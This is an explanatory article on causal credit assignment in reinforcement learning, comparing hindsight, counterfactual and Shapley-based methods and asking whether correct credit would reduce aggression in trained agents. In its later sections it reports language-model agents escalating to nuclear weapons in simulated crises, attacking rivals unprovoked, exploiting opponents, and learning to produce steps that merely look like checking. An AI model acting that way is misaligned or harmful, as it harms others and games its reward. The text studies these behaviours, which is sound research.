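*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses Shapley values to assign credit in language-model teams, partly because removing one agent at a time fails when agents duplicate each other's work. Exact Shapley values normally require running every possible subset of the team. The paper's method instead has a language model trace which statements in a single run depended on which others. On medical questions with three agents, it needed 85.7% fewer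 model calls than running the subsets, and its rankings had a 0.81 correlation with those from the full calculation. The accuracy of the credit depends on how well the language model judges these dependencies.

A fair division of the score can still be a bad reward to learn from. Suppose agent 3 could add 1 point to the team's score by attacking while its teammates guard. Its Shapley value would be 1 for attacking and 3.33 for guarding, so it would guard and the team would lose the extra point. Its difference reward would be 1 for attacking and 0 for guarding, so it would do better by attacking.

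A difference reward of zero also doesn't prove that aggression was unnecessary, because more agents may have attacked than the team needed. Suppose the team wins only if at least two agents attack, and all three do. Each attack gets a difference reward of zero because the other two are enough to win, and a developer might conclude that the team could win without attacking at all. To find the mistake, the developer would have to replace two agents' attacks at once, and a team of eight has 28 such pairs.

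## How can credit within one agent's sequence of actions be made causal?

A learner can make credit more causal by comparing the chance of an outcome after an action with the outcome's overall chance. In the threat game both chances are 90%, so a threat gets no credit even in a game that the agent wins. With an ordinary policy-gradient update, the threat's credit is zero only on average over many games.

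Several methods make this comparison. Hindsight credit assignment, counterfactual credit assignment and COCOA learn the necessary probabilities from the agent's own games, while counterfactual Shapley credit replays games in a simulator. All of them can remove false credit when their estimates are exact, but most can reintroduce some of it when the estimates are wrong.

### Working back from the outcome

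An action value looks forward, from an action to the rewards that are likely to follow. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed looking backward from the outcome. Their method, HCA, estimates h(a | s, outcome), the probability that the agent took action a in state s given what happened later. It then divides this by the probability the policy gave the action at the time:

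h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

If the outcome gives no information about the action, the ratio is 1. If the action made the outcome more likely, the ratio is above 1. By Bayes' rule, it equals the chance of the outcome after action a divided by its chance under the policy as a whole. HCA therefore credits an action with the following share of a later reward R:

(h/π − 1) × R

If an agent plays 100 threat games and threatens in half of them, it wins about 45 of the 50 games with threats and 45 of the 50 without. Threats came before 45 of the 90 wins, so h is 0.5, the same as π. The ratio is therefore 1 and the credit is zero. The credit is also zero for an agent that threatens 80% of the time, because 80% of its wins follow threats.

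If threats raised the win rate to 95%, they would come before 47.5 of every 92.5 wins. Then h would be about 0.514, and each win would give threats a credit of 0.027. Multiplying that credit by the overall win rate of 92.5% gives 0.025, which equals the advantage of threatening.

HCA also updates its estimates for every action after every game. A win after restraint changes the estimate for threats to the extent that threats would have made that win more or less likely. This helps when the agent rarely tries an action. In one of Harutyunyan and colleagues' tests, an agent walked along a chain of states towards a goal and could take a shortcut at any step. When the policy rarely chose the shortcut, ordinary estimates of the shortcut's advantage became unreliable, while HCA's stayed close to the true value.

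In another test, the first choice decided the final reward, but the states in between looked the same whichever choice the agent had made. Agents using TD-style estimates that covered only three steps failed to learn the right choice. Learning from full returns worked until the researchers added random rewards along the way. HCA performed best with the noise when it used the final state as the outcome.

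### When the return is the outcome

HCA can use the total return as the outcome instead of a later state. The credit for the action the agent took is then

(1 − π/h) × return

This formula also gives zero in every threat game, but it requires that each action could have produced every possible return. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) note in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that this version is biased in many environments, even with exact probabilities.

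For example, suppose a threat always earns 1 and restraint always earns 0.9. The return then shows which action the agent took, so h is 1 for that action. If the agent threatens 60% of the time, the credit is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for a threat and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for restraint. The average update pushes the agent away from threats, even though threats earn more. In the threat game, either action can lead to a win or a loss, so this problem doesn't arise.

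### A baseline that includes the luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. Alice plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, an ordinary baseline would be about 0, because Alice could not have known how good Megan was. Each of Alice's mistakes would then get a credit of about +1.

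After the game, however, Alice does know how good Megan is, and her own play didn't make Megan good. A baseline that includes Megan's skill would be close to 1, leaving almost no credit for Alice's mistakes. In general, counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) uses

credit = G − V(s, Φ)

Here Φ is a summary of what happened later, and V(s, Φ) is the expected return given both the starting state and that summary.

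In the threat game, suppose the opponent stumbles in 90% of games whether or not the agent threatens, and the agent wins exactly when the opponent stumbles. If Φ records the stumble, the baseline is 1 in every game the agent wins and 0 in every game it loses, so the credit is always zero. With an ordinary baseline, a single agent's tendency to threaten can still drift by chance.

This subtraction preserves credit for a real effect. Suppose the opponent still stumbles in 90% of games, but a threat now also wins half of the remaining games, while restraint wins none of them. If the agent threatens half the time, the baseline after a stumble is 1 and the credit is zero. Without a stumble, the baseline is 0.25, so a threat that wins gets +0.75, and either action gets −0.25 if the agent loses. All the credit comes from the 10% of games in which a threat could change the result.

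Mesnard and colleagues prove that this baseline leaves the average update unchanged if Φ is independent of the action given the state. The variance of the credit is then no higher than with an ordinary baseline.

### When the baseline gives away the action

The independence condition matters because without it the credit can miss a real effect. Suppose the agent wins exactly when the opponent retreats, and the opponent retreats in 95% of games with threats and 90% of games without. If Φ records the retreat, the baseline again equals the result in every game, so the credit is zero even though threats raise the win rate by 5 points. If threats lowered the win rate to 80%, the credit would still be zero, and the agent would not learn to stop making them. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of "learned helplessness", since the learner treats every result as luck.

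A leak can also make an action appear to have an effect when it has none. In the earlier example, every threat makes the opponent retreat without changing the win rate, and the critic, which sees only retreats, gives threats 6.7 points of false credit. If Φ records the retreat and the learner subtracts the same critic's estimate as a hindsight baseline, threats get 6.7 points of false blame instead. The opponent's retreat after every threat raises the baseline to 0.933, but the agent still wins only 90% of those games.

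CCA trains several networks together to stop Φ from revealing the agent's action. One computes Φ from the whole game, another predicts the return from Φ, and a third predicts the agent's action from Φ. Training penalises the first network whenever Φ allows a better prediction of the action than the policy's own probabilities do.

Mesnard and colleagues tested the penalty on a one-step task in which the agent had to match a number between −10 and 10. They added random noise to the reward and gave the learner feedback that mixed information about the noise and the action. As the noise increased, the ordinary policy gradient got much worse, while CCA was largely unaffected. With very little noise, CCA did somewhat worse than the ordinary policy gradient, because Φ still contained traces of the action and part of the learner's success was therefore credited to luck. Weakening the penalty made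 performance much worse.

In another, longer task, the agent could pick up a key, then collected ten apples, and finally opened a door for a reward of 1 if it had the key. In the noisy version, every apple in a game was worth either 1 or 10, so the apples alone could change the return by 90 points, whether or not the agent had the key. An ordinary actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. CCA reached that rate much sooner and also did better than both versions of HCA.

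If Φ does contain information about the action, the learner can correct for this by multiplying the baseline by π(a | s) divided by the probability of the action given s and Φ. This restores the right average, but it can add noise, and it fails if Φ rules out an action. It would fail in the retreat example because, if the opponent stands firm, the agent can't have threatened.

Another approach is to learn a model of the environment and use it to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Look Back* (2026) builds its baselines with such a model, which learns from ordinary play and doesn't need matched pairs of real and alternative games.

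### Crediting the reward instead of the state

COCOA, the method of Meulemans and colleagues, measures how much an action changes the chance of a particular rewarding outcome, u:

w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

In the threat game, this is 0.9/0.9 − 1 = 0 for a win. If threats raised the win rate to 95% and the agent threatened half the time, it would be 0.95/0.925 − 1 = 0.027, as with HCA. By Bayes' rule, the two formulas are equivalent when they use the same outcome. HCA uses the whole state in which the reward arrived as the outcome. COCOA replaces that state with the reward itself or the object that produced it.

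This matters because a detailed state usually contains traces of what the agent did. Suppose a threat leaves the opponent standing a little further away, and the agent then wins. The final positions show that the agent threatened, so h is 1. With π at 0.5, the ratio is 2, so the threat gets a credit of +1 for the win and restraint gets −1. At α = 0.2, θ rises by 0.1, the same amount as under the plain policy gradient without a baseline. The threat helped cause that exact final state, but without it the agent would have been just as likely to win in a slightly different one.

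Meulemans and colleagues prove that hindsight credit assignment (HCA) becomes identical to the plain policy gradient when every sequence of actions leads to its own state. They expect nearly the same result whenever an agent learns from images or other detailed observations. The update is still correct on average, but HCA no longer removes the noise it was meant to remove.

They compared the methods on a simpler version of the key task, with 100 steps between the key and the door and apples of varying value in between. The task was small, so they could calculate the exact probabilities. With these, COCOA learned to fetch the treasure almost immediately, while HCA did barely better than the plain policy gradient. The state recorded whether the agent had the key, so HCA credited picking up the key every time the agent ate an apple. COCOA also did best when neural networks had to learn the probabilities.

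If COCOA identifies rewards only by their size, it can credit an action for the wrong reward when two different things are worth the same. Suppose an agent threatens in half of its games and wins 90% of games whether or not it threatens. A win is worth 1, and half of the threats also make the opponent drop a coin worth 1. The agent then collects an average of 1.4 rewards of size 1 after a threat and 0.9 after restraint, or 1.15 overall. COCOA gives threats a credit of 1.4/1.15 − 1 = 0.22 for each of these rewards, including the wins, which the threats did not cause. The total credit is still right on average, because the coins are a real benefit of threatening. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one type of apple, this version of COCOA did noticeably worse, while a version that learned to recognise the objects behind the rewards continued to do well.

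### Replaying the game with several actions changed

The methods so far consider one action at a time. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) also considers combinations of actions. It applies Shapley values, which the previous section used to divide a score among teammates, to the successive actions of one agent.

The method starts from a recorded game with return Y. It picks a set of steps, Z, replaces the actions at those steps with fresh draws from a comparison policy, and replays the game to get a new return, Y(Z). The credit for the action at step t is

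φ_t = Σ weight(Z) × [ Y(Z) − Y(Z with t added) ]

The sum covers every set Z that leaves out step t. In a game of T steps, the weight of a set with k steps is k!(T − k − 1)!/T!, and the weights add up to 1. During training, the comparison policy is the agent's own policy. The replay reuses the recorded result at any step where the state and action both match the original game, and draws a new result at all other steps.

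Li, Lee and Bareinboim set four criteria for causal credit and argue that their values meet them all:

- An action that doesn't cause the outcome gets zero credit.
- An action that does cause it gets some credit.
- An action gets less credit if the comparison policy would probably have taken it anyway.
- When the comparison policy is the same, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

The credits also add up to the difference between the recorded return and the return with every action replaced.

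### Skill and Luck

Their main example is a game in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the Skill branch, the correct final action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the Luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 by coin toss, whatever the agent does. The agent initially chooses all its actions at random.

Suppose the game has only two steps, and the agent chooses Skill and then the right last action. The table shows the average reward when the replay replaces different actions.

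| Actions replaced | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| First only | 0.75 |
| Last only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Replacing only the first action gives 0.75 because the agent chooses Skill again in half of the replays, keeps the right last action and wins, while in the other half it goes to Luck and wins half the time. The last action's credit is the average of 1 − 0.5 and 0.75 − 0.5, which is 0.375. The first action's credit is the average of 1 − 0.75 and 0.5 − 0.5, which is 0.125.

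On the Luck branch, the last action gets zero credit if the coin toss comes before it, because every replay that stays on that branch keeps the same toss. The first action gets +0.25 after a lucky toss and −0.25 after an unlucky one, so its average credit is zero. Choosing Skill and following it up correctly therefore earns the first action more credit, on average, than choosing Luck.

The order of events also matters in the threat game. If the opponent stumbles before the threat, the replay keeps the stumble, and the threat gets zero credit in every game. If the game has only one step, changing the threat to restraint also redraws the luck. An agent that threatens half the time would then get a credit of 0.05 for a threat that won and −0.45 for one that lost. These credits average zero over nine wins and one loss, but each one still moves the agent, so it would drift. It would drift more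 slowly than with an ordinary baseline, because the credits are half the size.

### Why the paper faults methods that should give zero

Li, Lee and Bareinboim report that, of the methods they tested on this example, only the ordinary advantage and their own method gave zero credit to the last action on the Luck branch. This is surprising because the exact formulas for HCA and COCOA also give zero there. The last action doesn't change the chance of a reward, so the ratio in those formulas is 1.

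The paper's appendix suggests several reasons. It lists HCA's credit as the ratio h/π without subtracting 1, so an irrelevant action gets a credit of 1. It also gives partial marks to methods that meet a criterion in principle but not in practice, such as CCA. CCA's credit is zero only if the learned summary Φ captures the coin toss, because any luck that Φ doesn't capture stays in the credit. The appendix gives COCOA full marks for assigning zero credit to non-causal actions, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the Luck branch.

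The more substantial objection, from Li, Lee and Bareinboim, is that looking at each action in isolation misses what it can achieve together with later ones. While the agent acts at random, it wins half the time whichever first action it takes. Choosing Skill first therefore has zero advantage, and COCOA gives it zero credit (0.5/0.5 − 1). Li, Lee and Bareinboim's method gives that choice a credit of 0.125 when the right last action follows.

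But it also gives the same choice −0.125 when the wrong last action follows, so the choice's average credit is zero as well. Under all of these methods, choosing Skill has no average benefit until the agent has learned what to do there, but the methods differ in how they assign credit in a particular game. For a useless threat, that difference matters less than whether the method gives the threat zero credit.

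### Does the best policy stay the same?

Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that replacing the original rewards with Shapley credits leaves the best policy unchanged. The credits in a game add up to Y minus the return from a replay in which every action is new. The replay's return doesn't depend on the actions the agent actually took, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, as with an ordinary baseline.

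The argument seems to work only if the comparison policy stays fixed while the agent's policy changes. If the comparison policy always equals the agent's current policy, the credits add up to zero on average whether the agent wins 95% of its games or 10%, so their average total can't identify the best policy. The argument still works for a single update if the learner treats the comparison policy as a frozen copy of its current policy.

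The proof also covers the total credit for a game. When each action gets only its own credit, the average update can be smaller than usual. In the two-step game above, the correct last action on the Skill branch gets 0.375, while its advantage is 0.5. The sign is still right, so the agent learns the correct action.

### Results against earlier methods

The researchers combined Shapley credits with PPO and compared this with ordinary PPO, the plain policy gradient and eight earlier credit methods. They counted a run as a success if the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time at every step that mattered, for 200 games in a row.

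In the first experiment, each method ran 50 times on a 100-step version of Skill and Luck. Without noise in the rewards, several earlier methods matched or beat the new one. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, the new method did best, and ordinary PPO and the plain policy gradient failed.

Another test resembled a combination lock. The agent had to make up to 25 correct moves in a row to earn the full reward, and at every step it could take a smaller reward and stop. All the methods started with one recorded success. Only the new method kept working beyond 10 steps, and every earlier method had collapsed by 15. The new method needed both its credits and a memory that replayed games with large credits more often. Its performance still fell in the longest versions, because a replay with several changed actions almost never completes the lock.

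The test closest to a long game full of useless threats had 100 steps, and only the first affected the final reward. With heavy noise, the new method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for the plain policy gradient and 5% for PPO. It needed about a quarter as many games, but each required a second simulated game, so it used about half as many simulated steps overall. With 16 replays per game in the combination lock, the method no longer saved any simulation.

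These are small tasks with simple rules, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The credit a step receives also depends on the policy used for comparison. In the researchers' example, an agent fetched a key, opened a door and reached a goal in 13 steps. Nearly every step deserved about the same credit when the agent was compared with one that acts at random, but the steps after the door got almost none when it was compared with one that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. Similarly, a threat could earn credit if the comparison is with an agent that acts at random, but none if it is with one that plays sensibly without threats.

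### What each method has to get right

The table compares the four methods in the threat game.

| Method | Credit with exact values | What it needs | How false credit can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA | Zero in every game, unless the later state reveals the threat | The probability of each action, given what happened later | The estimate is wrong or lags behind the policy |
| CCA | Zero in every game, if Φ captures all the luck | A summary of later events that doesn't reveal the action | Φ misses some luck or contains traces of the action |
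| COCOA | Zero in every game | The probability of each action, given the reward | The estimate is wrong, or different rewards look the same |
| Counterfactual Shapley | Zero on average, and in every game if the luck comes first | A simulator that can return to earlier states | Too few replays, or a critic that misjudges how replays would end |

Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter a lot, so the first column of results can make these methods look safer than they are. Suppose an agent threatens half the time, and HCA estimates h from 100 wins. The estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If it is 55%, every win gives threats positive credit and restraint negative credit. At α = 0.2, θ then rises by about 0.009 per game on average, more than three times the rise from a threat that really increases the win rate from 90% to 95%.

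The plain policy gradient is noisy, but it has no estimate that could be wrong in this way. Hindsight methods remove some of that noise but risk bias for as long as their estimates are wrong. Mesnard and colleagues suspect that this bias is why HCA struggled even in the low-noise version of the key task.

An estimate can also go out of date. The probability that a win followed a threat depends on how often the agent threatens, so it changes as the agent learns. If the agent has just cut its threats from 60% to 50% of games and the estimate is still 60%, threats will get false credit. If it has just started threatening more and the estimate hasn't caught up, they will get false blame. Either error pushes the agent back towards its old behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the network the policy's current probabilities as an extra input. They attribute a similar idea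 to Alipov and colleagues, whose paper *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning from limited data as one of the main open questions for HCA. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) estimates the ratio directly, instead of estimating h and dividing, to try to make it more stable.

For small problems, counting may be enough. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses a test based on how often events occur together to mark each step as relevant or irrelevant, so irrelevant steps get no credit. According to the paper, this test is exact and easy to check, but less general than methods like CCA and COCOA that learn a model. In the threat game, an agent could compare its win rates with and without threats, though it would need many games for a precise comparison.

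### Single steps of a language-model agent

A language-model agent may search the web, run code and write messages for dozens of turns before it gets a reward. By July 2026, Zhang had found 56 methods for assigning credit in this kind of training, including 31 for agents that act over many turns. Most of the 56 don't measure causal effects directly. They may use a separate model to score how useful each step looks, or a critic to estimate the agent's chance of success from that step. Zhang argues that such scores are stand-ins for causal credit until someone has checked them against real reruns.

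*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) similarly argues that existing methods often reward a step because it looks like searching, reflecting or checking, whether or not it helps the agent succeed. An agent can therefore learn to produce such steps even when they don't help. The paper proposes changing a step, for instance by deleting it, and estimating how much that changes the chance of a verified success. The method also screens out changes that wouldn't make a valid comparison. A forceful message to another party could be tested in the same way, by rerunning the task without it.

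The clearest results so far come from the message-replacement method in the previous section. But the agents in that work solved mathematics problems, where the written record contained everything the later agents needed.

Most agents that use tools don't have such a complete record. Feeding the same text back into the model doesn't restore a website, a database or another person's state of mind. It may not even restore the model exactly, because its internal memory and random draws can differ. Zhang recommends rerunning the same step several times unchanged to see how much the results vary. In a close reading of 42 of the methods, 19 had some way to handle limited replay and only 10 dealt with information missing from the record.

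Reruns also take a lot of computation. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and a step raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points. A researcher would need roughly 800 independent runs with the step and 800 without it to measure that effect to within about 2.5 points. In the software-engineering setup described earlier, a full run averaged 131,000 tokens, so rerunning the second half of the task 1,600 times would take about 100 million tokens to assign credit to a single step. Using the same random draws in both versions can reduce the number of runs needed, but only where the researcher controls those draws.

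## Would correct credit make an agent less aggressive?

Correct credit makes an agent less aggressive only if its aggression was making it win less often. If aggression helps the agent win, correct credit strengthens it. If aggression makes no difference, correct credit leaves it at its current level.

The plain policy gradient already pushes in the right direction on average in all three cases, so correct credit mostly makes learning more reliable. Suppose threats raise an agent's win rate from 90% to 95%. With noisy credit, a few agents will drift towards restraint by chance. Correcting the credit lets nearly all of them learn to threaten, which makes the group as a whole more aggressive.

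Aggression can take a long time to fade even when it lowers an agent's chance of winning. If threats lower the win rate to 80%, an agent that threatens in 90% of its games needs about 660 games, on average, to get down to threatening in 50% of them at α = 0.2. An agent that starts at 99% needs about 5,400, because it so rarely plays a game without threatening.

### Replacing the aggressive act

A researcher can find out which case applies by using Zhang's replay procedure on many saved games. The researcher restarts each game just before an aggressive act, once with that act and once with a non-aggressive one instead, and compares the two win rates.

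Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this design to study language-model agents that had failed at simulated office work, such as refunding customers. Five times, they restored the exact state before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue. They also ran five continuations with the agent's original action, which they call a placebo, and subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

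Replays with the original act are necessary even though the result of the original game is already known. Suppose a researcher picks 100 threat games that the agent won after a threat, replaces each threat with restraint, and replays them with fresh luck. The agent wins about 90. Compared with the original 100 wins, the threats seem to have added 10 wins. But replaying the games with the threats left in also gives about 90 wins, so the threats added nothing.

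The number of games needed depends on the size of the effect. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680 games

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The games should start from different saved situations, because results from 680 replays of one situation would apply only to that situation. Detecting a fall of one point takes nearly 15,000 games per version.

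Finding no difference in win rate doesn't prove that the threats were useless. If the agent wins 90% of 680 games in each version, the threats could still raise or lower its true win rate by about 3 percentage points.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses restarts to train software-engineering agents, warns that a single pair of continuations doesn't establish what an action contributed. In its example, an agent read a test file and later fixed a bug. In the replay, the agent read the documentation instead and failed, so reading the test file got a credit of 1. In the threat game, a useless threat would get a credit of +1 in 9% of such pairs and −1 in another 9%.

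In longer games, if the researcher replaces one threat, the agent may make the same threat a move later, and the test then measures only the effect of a short delay. A third version of the game could block aggressive acts until the end. But an agent that has never had to play without threats may do so badly, which would make the threats look more useful than they are.

### Opponents must be free to respond

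Aggression mostly works by changing what the opponent does next, so a researcher who replays a game with restraint in place of a threat can misjudge the threat by reusing the opponent's recorded moves. If the threat made the opponent retreat, the opponent still retreats in the replay, and the threat looks useless. If the threat provoked the opponent to hit back, the replay still includes the blow, and the test misses the harm the threat did.

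The opponent may also need to be able to learn. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes agents that punish others for failing to cooperate. When the researchers made one version's punishment less flexible and trained it against copies of itself, the copies learned to avoid punishment by cooperating more, and punishment became rare. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the same agents kept punishing at a high rate. A replacement test that covers one game against opponents that can't learn would miss any benefit that appears only after the opponent changes its behavior.

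Results for one set of opponents may not hold for another. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), an agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, raised its own reward while lowering its opponent's. The researchers then trained agents the same way against opponents designed to be hard to exploit, and these agents learned to cooperate.

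*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) found a similar dependence between two agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. One always moved straight, and the other went around it and did slightly worse as a result. Moving straight works as long as the other agent gives way. A replacement test on this pair would correctly show that moving straight helps, but it would not reliably predict what happens when both agents move straight.

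### Gathering, where aggression pays

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known study of aggression in trained agents. In its game, Gathering, two players collect apples for 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam. Two hits remove a rival from the game for a set time, but the hits themselves don't add or subtract points for either player.

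The researchers trained agents with DQN for 40 million steps and measured aggression as the rate at which they fired the beam while both players were active. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They fired much less where apples were plentiful.

A small example shows why correct credit would keep this aggression. Suppose two players would each collect 5 of the next 10 apples, and removing the rival takes as long as collecting one apple. The shooter then gets 9 apples instead of 5, so its credit for the attack is +4. Now suppose apples are so plentiful that each player collects them as fast as it can move. Removing the rival brings no extra apples, and the shooter still misses one while attacking, so the credit is −1.

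Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves. Agents that discounted future rewards less were more aggressive, probably because an attack benefits the attacker only later. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival. So agents better equipped to learn a delayed or complicated benefit attacked more. But agents with a larger store of past experience were less aggressive, apparently because it helped them learn to dodge.

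To test whether aggression increased reward, the researchers played policies trained under scarcity and policies trained under plenty against each other. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which the aggressive policy earned more against either kind of rival, but two peaceful players did better than two aggressive ones. Two aggressive players tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never got.

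This is good evidence that aggressive policies brought more reward, but it doesn't show that every shot did. The comparison swapped whole policies, which may have differed in other ways. Some shots during training were also random. Even at the end of training, the agents chose a random action in 10% of steps, and firing was one of eight actions, so random choice alone produced a shot in about 1.25% of steps.

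The credit also depends on whose reward it measures. If the designer rewarded both players for the total number of apples, an attack would rarely earn anything, because one player alone seldom collects more apples than two players together. The agents would then have a reason to stop attacking, but only because the designer had changed the reward.

### Has anyone run the test?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced a trained agent's aggressive acts one at a time and compared its win rates. Several recent studies measure something similar.

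In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) returned to Gathering with ten players. Instead of training neural networks, Gallego had a language model write a program for playing the game, and all ten players ran it. The model then revised the program three times. In one condition, Gallego gave the model only the average reward per player. In the other, Gallego also gave it measures of how equal, sustainable and peaceful the game had been, but still instructed it to maximise reward.

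With the reward alone, the model wrote elaborate combat routines that, according to Gallego, "waste actions". With the extra measures, it divided the map into territories and wrote no attacks. The table shows the average number of apples that all players together collected per step.

| Model that wrote the program | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
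| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |

The peaceful programs did about as well, so the fighting probably wasn't helping. That makes sense because every player ran the same program and the score was their average, so taking apples from a rival didn't raise the score. But the programs also differed in how they moved around the map. A cleaner test would delete the combat routines from the aggressive programs and change nothing else.

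Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, studied aggression that evolved instead of being learned. Their simulated creatures had no reward signal. Those that found enough food and water made slightly altered copies of themselves, and a creature that killed another could eat what it had been carrying. Creatures that could see their surroundings evolved better foraging and attacking behaviour than those that couldn't. Natural selection can therefore favour attacks without any credit assignment. But both groups could attack, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the attacks helped.

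In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other or copies of themselves. The side that the scenario cast as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If both sides were equally likely to win, the aggressor would win at least 10 of 18 games 41% of the time. Opponents backed down after only 4 of the 28 turns in which a model used nuclear weapons, but judging whether the attacks helped requires knowing how often the same opponents would have backed down after a milder move.

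In Payne's results, GPT-5.2's aggression looks more like a cause of its wins. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games against other models. Under a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. However, the deadline games used different scenarios, and the opponents behaved differently in them. Gemini, for instance, twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs. Also, none of the models had been trained on the game, so they hadn't learned their aggression from winning it.

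Aggression and success can also be associated because success leads to aggression. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play the board game Diplomacy and found that they became more aggressive as they acquired more units. Winners would therefore appear more aggressive than losers even if aggression had not helped them win.

The most vivid case of harmful aggression is a single run in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulates language-model agents with different moral outlooks. A selfish agent decided that another selfish agent was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it without provocation. It kept attacking for several rounds while its victim tried to negotiate with a group of cooperative agents. The group later killed the attacker, which by then had no allies. The attacks look like a mistake, but nobody replayed the run without them, and the group might have killed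 the attacker anyway.

### Why zero credit doesn't unlearn a habit

Suppose a replacement test shows that an agent's threats make no difference, and its developer switches to a method that gives them exactly zero credit. The update is

Δθ = α × credit × (a − p)

With zero credit, θ doesn't change, whatever the agent does. An agent that threatened in 95% of its games before the switch will still threaten in 95% afterwards. Only something outside this choice could change the habit, such as parameters shared with other situations.

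With the old, noisy method, the agent might have drifted back towards restraint by luck. Correct credit removes that chance, along with the chance of the agent becoming more aggressive. It is therefore better at preventing a useless habit than at curing one. Even prevention is limited, because an agent that starts out threatening half the time will keep doing so.

### Charging for threats

The simplest way to get rid of a useless threat is to charge for it. If each threat costs 0.05, the agent's average return is 0.85 after a threat and 0.90 after restraint. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, θ falls on average by

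0.2 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0025 per game

Luck moves θ much further than that in any one game. Without a baseline, the variance of each update is about 0.009, so after n games luck has typically moved θ by √(0.009n), while the cost has lowered it by 0.0025n. The two are equal when

n = 0.009 / 0.0025² = 1,440 games

With a baseline of 0.9, the variance is 0.0009, and the effect of the cost matches the typical random variation after 144 games. By then the cost has lowered the average probability of a threat to about 41%, and roughly five out of six agents are below 50%. These figures use the step sizes at p = 0.5. Both effects shrink as an agent moves away from that point, so the figure of 1,440 is only a rough guide.

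An established habit takes much longer to change. With the same penalty, an agent that threatens in 95% of its games needs about 2,500 games, on average, to drop to 50%, and one that threatens in 99% needs about 10,800.

Unlike a credit method that leaves the best policy unchanged, a penalty for threats changes which policy is best. With a penalty of 0.05 per threat, the agent will give up any threat that raises its chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points. The developer may want that, but setting the penalty means deciding how much winning to give up for fewer threats. Someone also has to define what counts as a threat, and an agent could learn to intimidate opponents in ways the definition misses.

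Research games penalize firing differently. In Cleanup, the other game in Gallego's experiments, a player loses 1 point for firing a beam that takes 50 points from its target. In the apple-collecting game of *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), firing deducts no points, but it uses time the player could have spent collecting apples. A useless shot in that game is still slightly harmful to the shooter, so correct credit would slowly discourage it.

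### Entropy bonuses and starting policies

Many learners also get a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their choices are. The bonus keeps the agent exploring and weakens useless habits, but it pulls the agent towards an even mixture of actions. In the threat game, it pulls an agent towards threatening 50% of the time, whether the agent starts at 95% or 5%. With more actions, the amount of aggression it favours depends on the share of actions that are aggressive. In Gathering, where one action in eight fires the beam, the bonus alone would lead the agent to fire in 12.5% of steps.

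A different method penalises the agent for moving away from a starting policy. Developers often do this when training language models, to stop them from losing abilities. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies' action probabilities are identical.

If β is the strength of the bonus or penalty, and D is the value of threatening minus the value of restraint, the agent settles at

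entropy bonus: θ = D/β

penalty for leaving the starting policy: θ = θ₀ + D/β

where θ₀ is the starting policy's log-odds of threatening. The table shows how often the agent ends up threatening when threats don't affect its wins and β = 0.05.

| Training method | No cost | Cost of 0.05 per threat |
|---|---|---|
| Correct credit only | Stays where it was | Falls towards 0% |
| With an entropy bonus | 50% | 27% |
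| With a penalty for leaving a policy that threatens 80% of the time | 80% | 60% |
| With a penalty for leaving a policy that threatens 5% of the time | 5% | 2% |

Only the cost applies specifically to threats. The penalty discourages any departure from the starting policy, whether that policy was good or bad. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. If a developer trained it further on such games with a strong penalty, the penalty would tend to preserve that behaviour even if the weapons never helped it win. If the starting policy is restrained, the penalty instead helps to stop useless aggression from developing.

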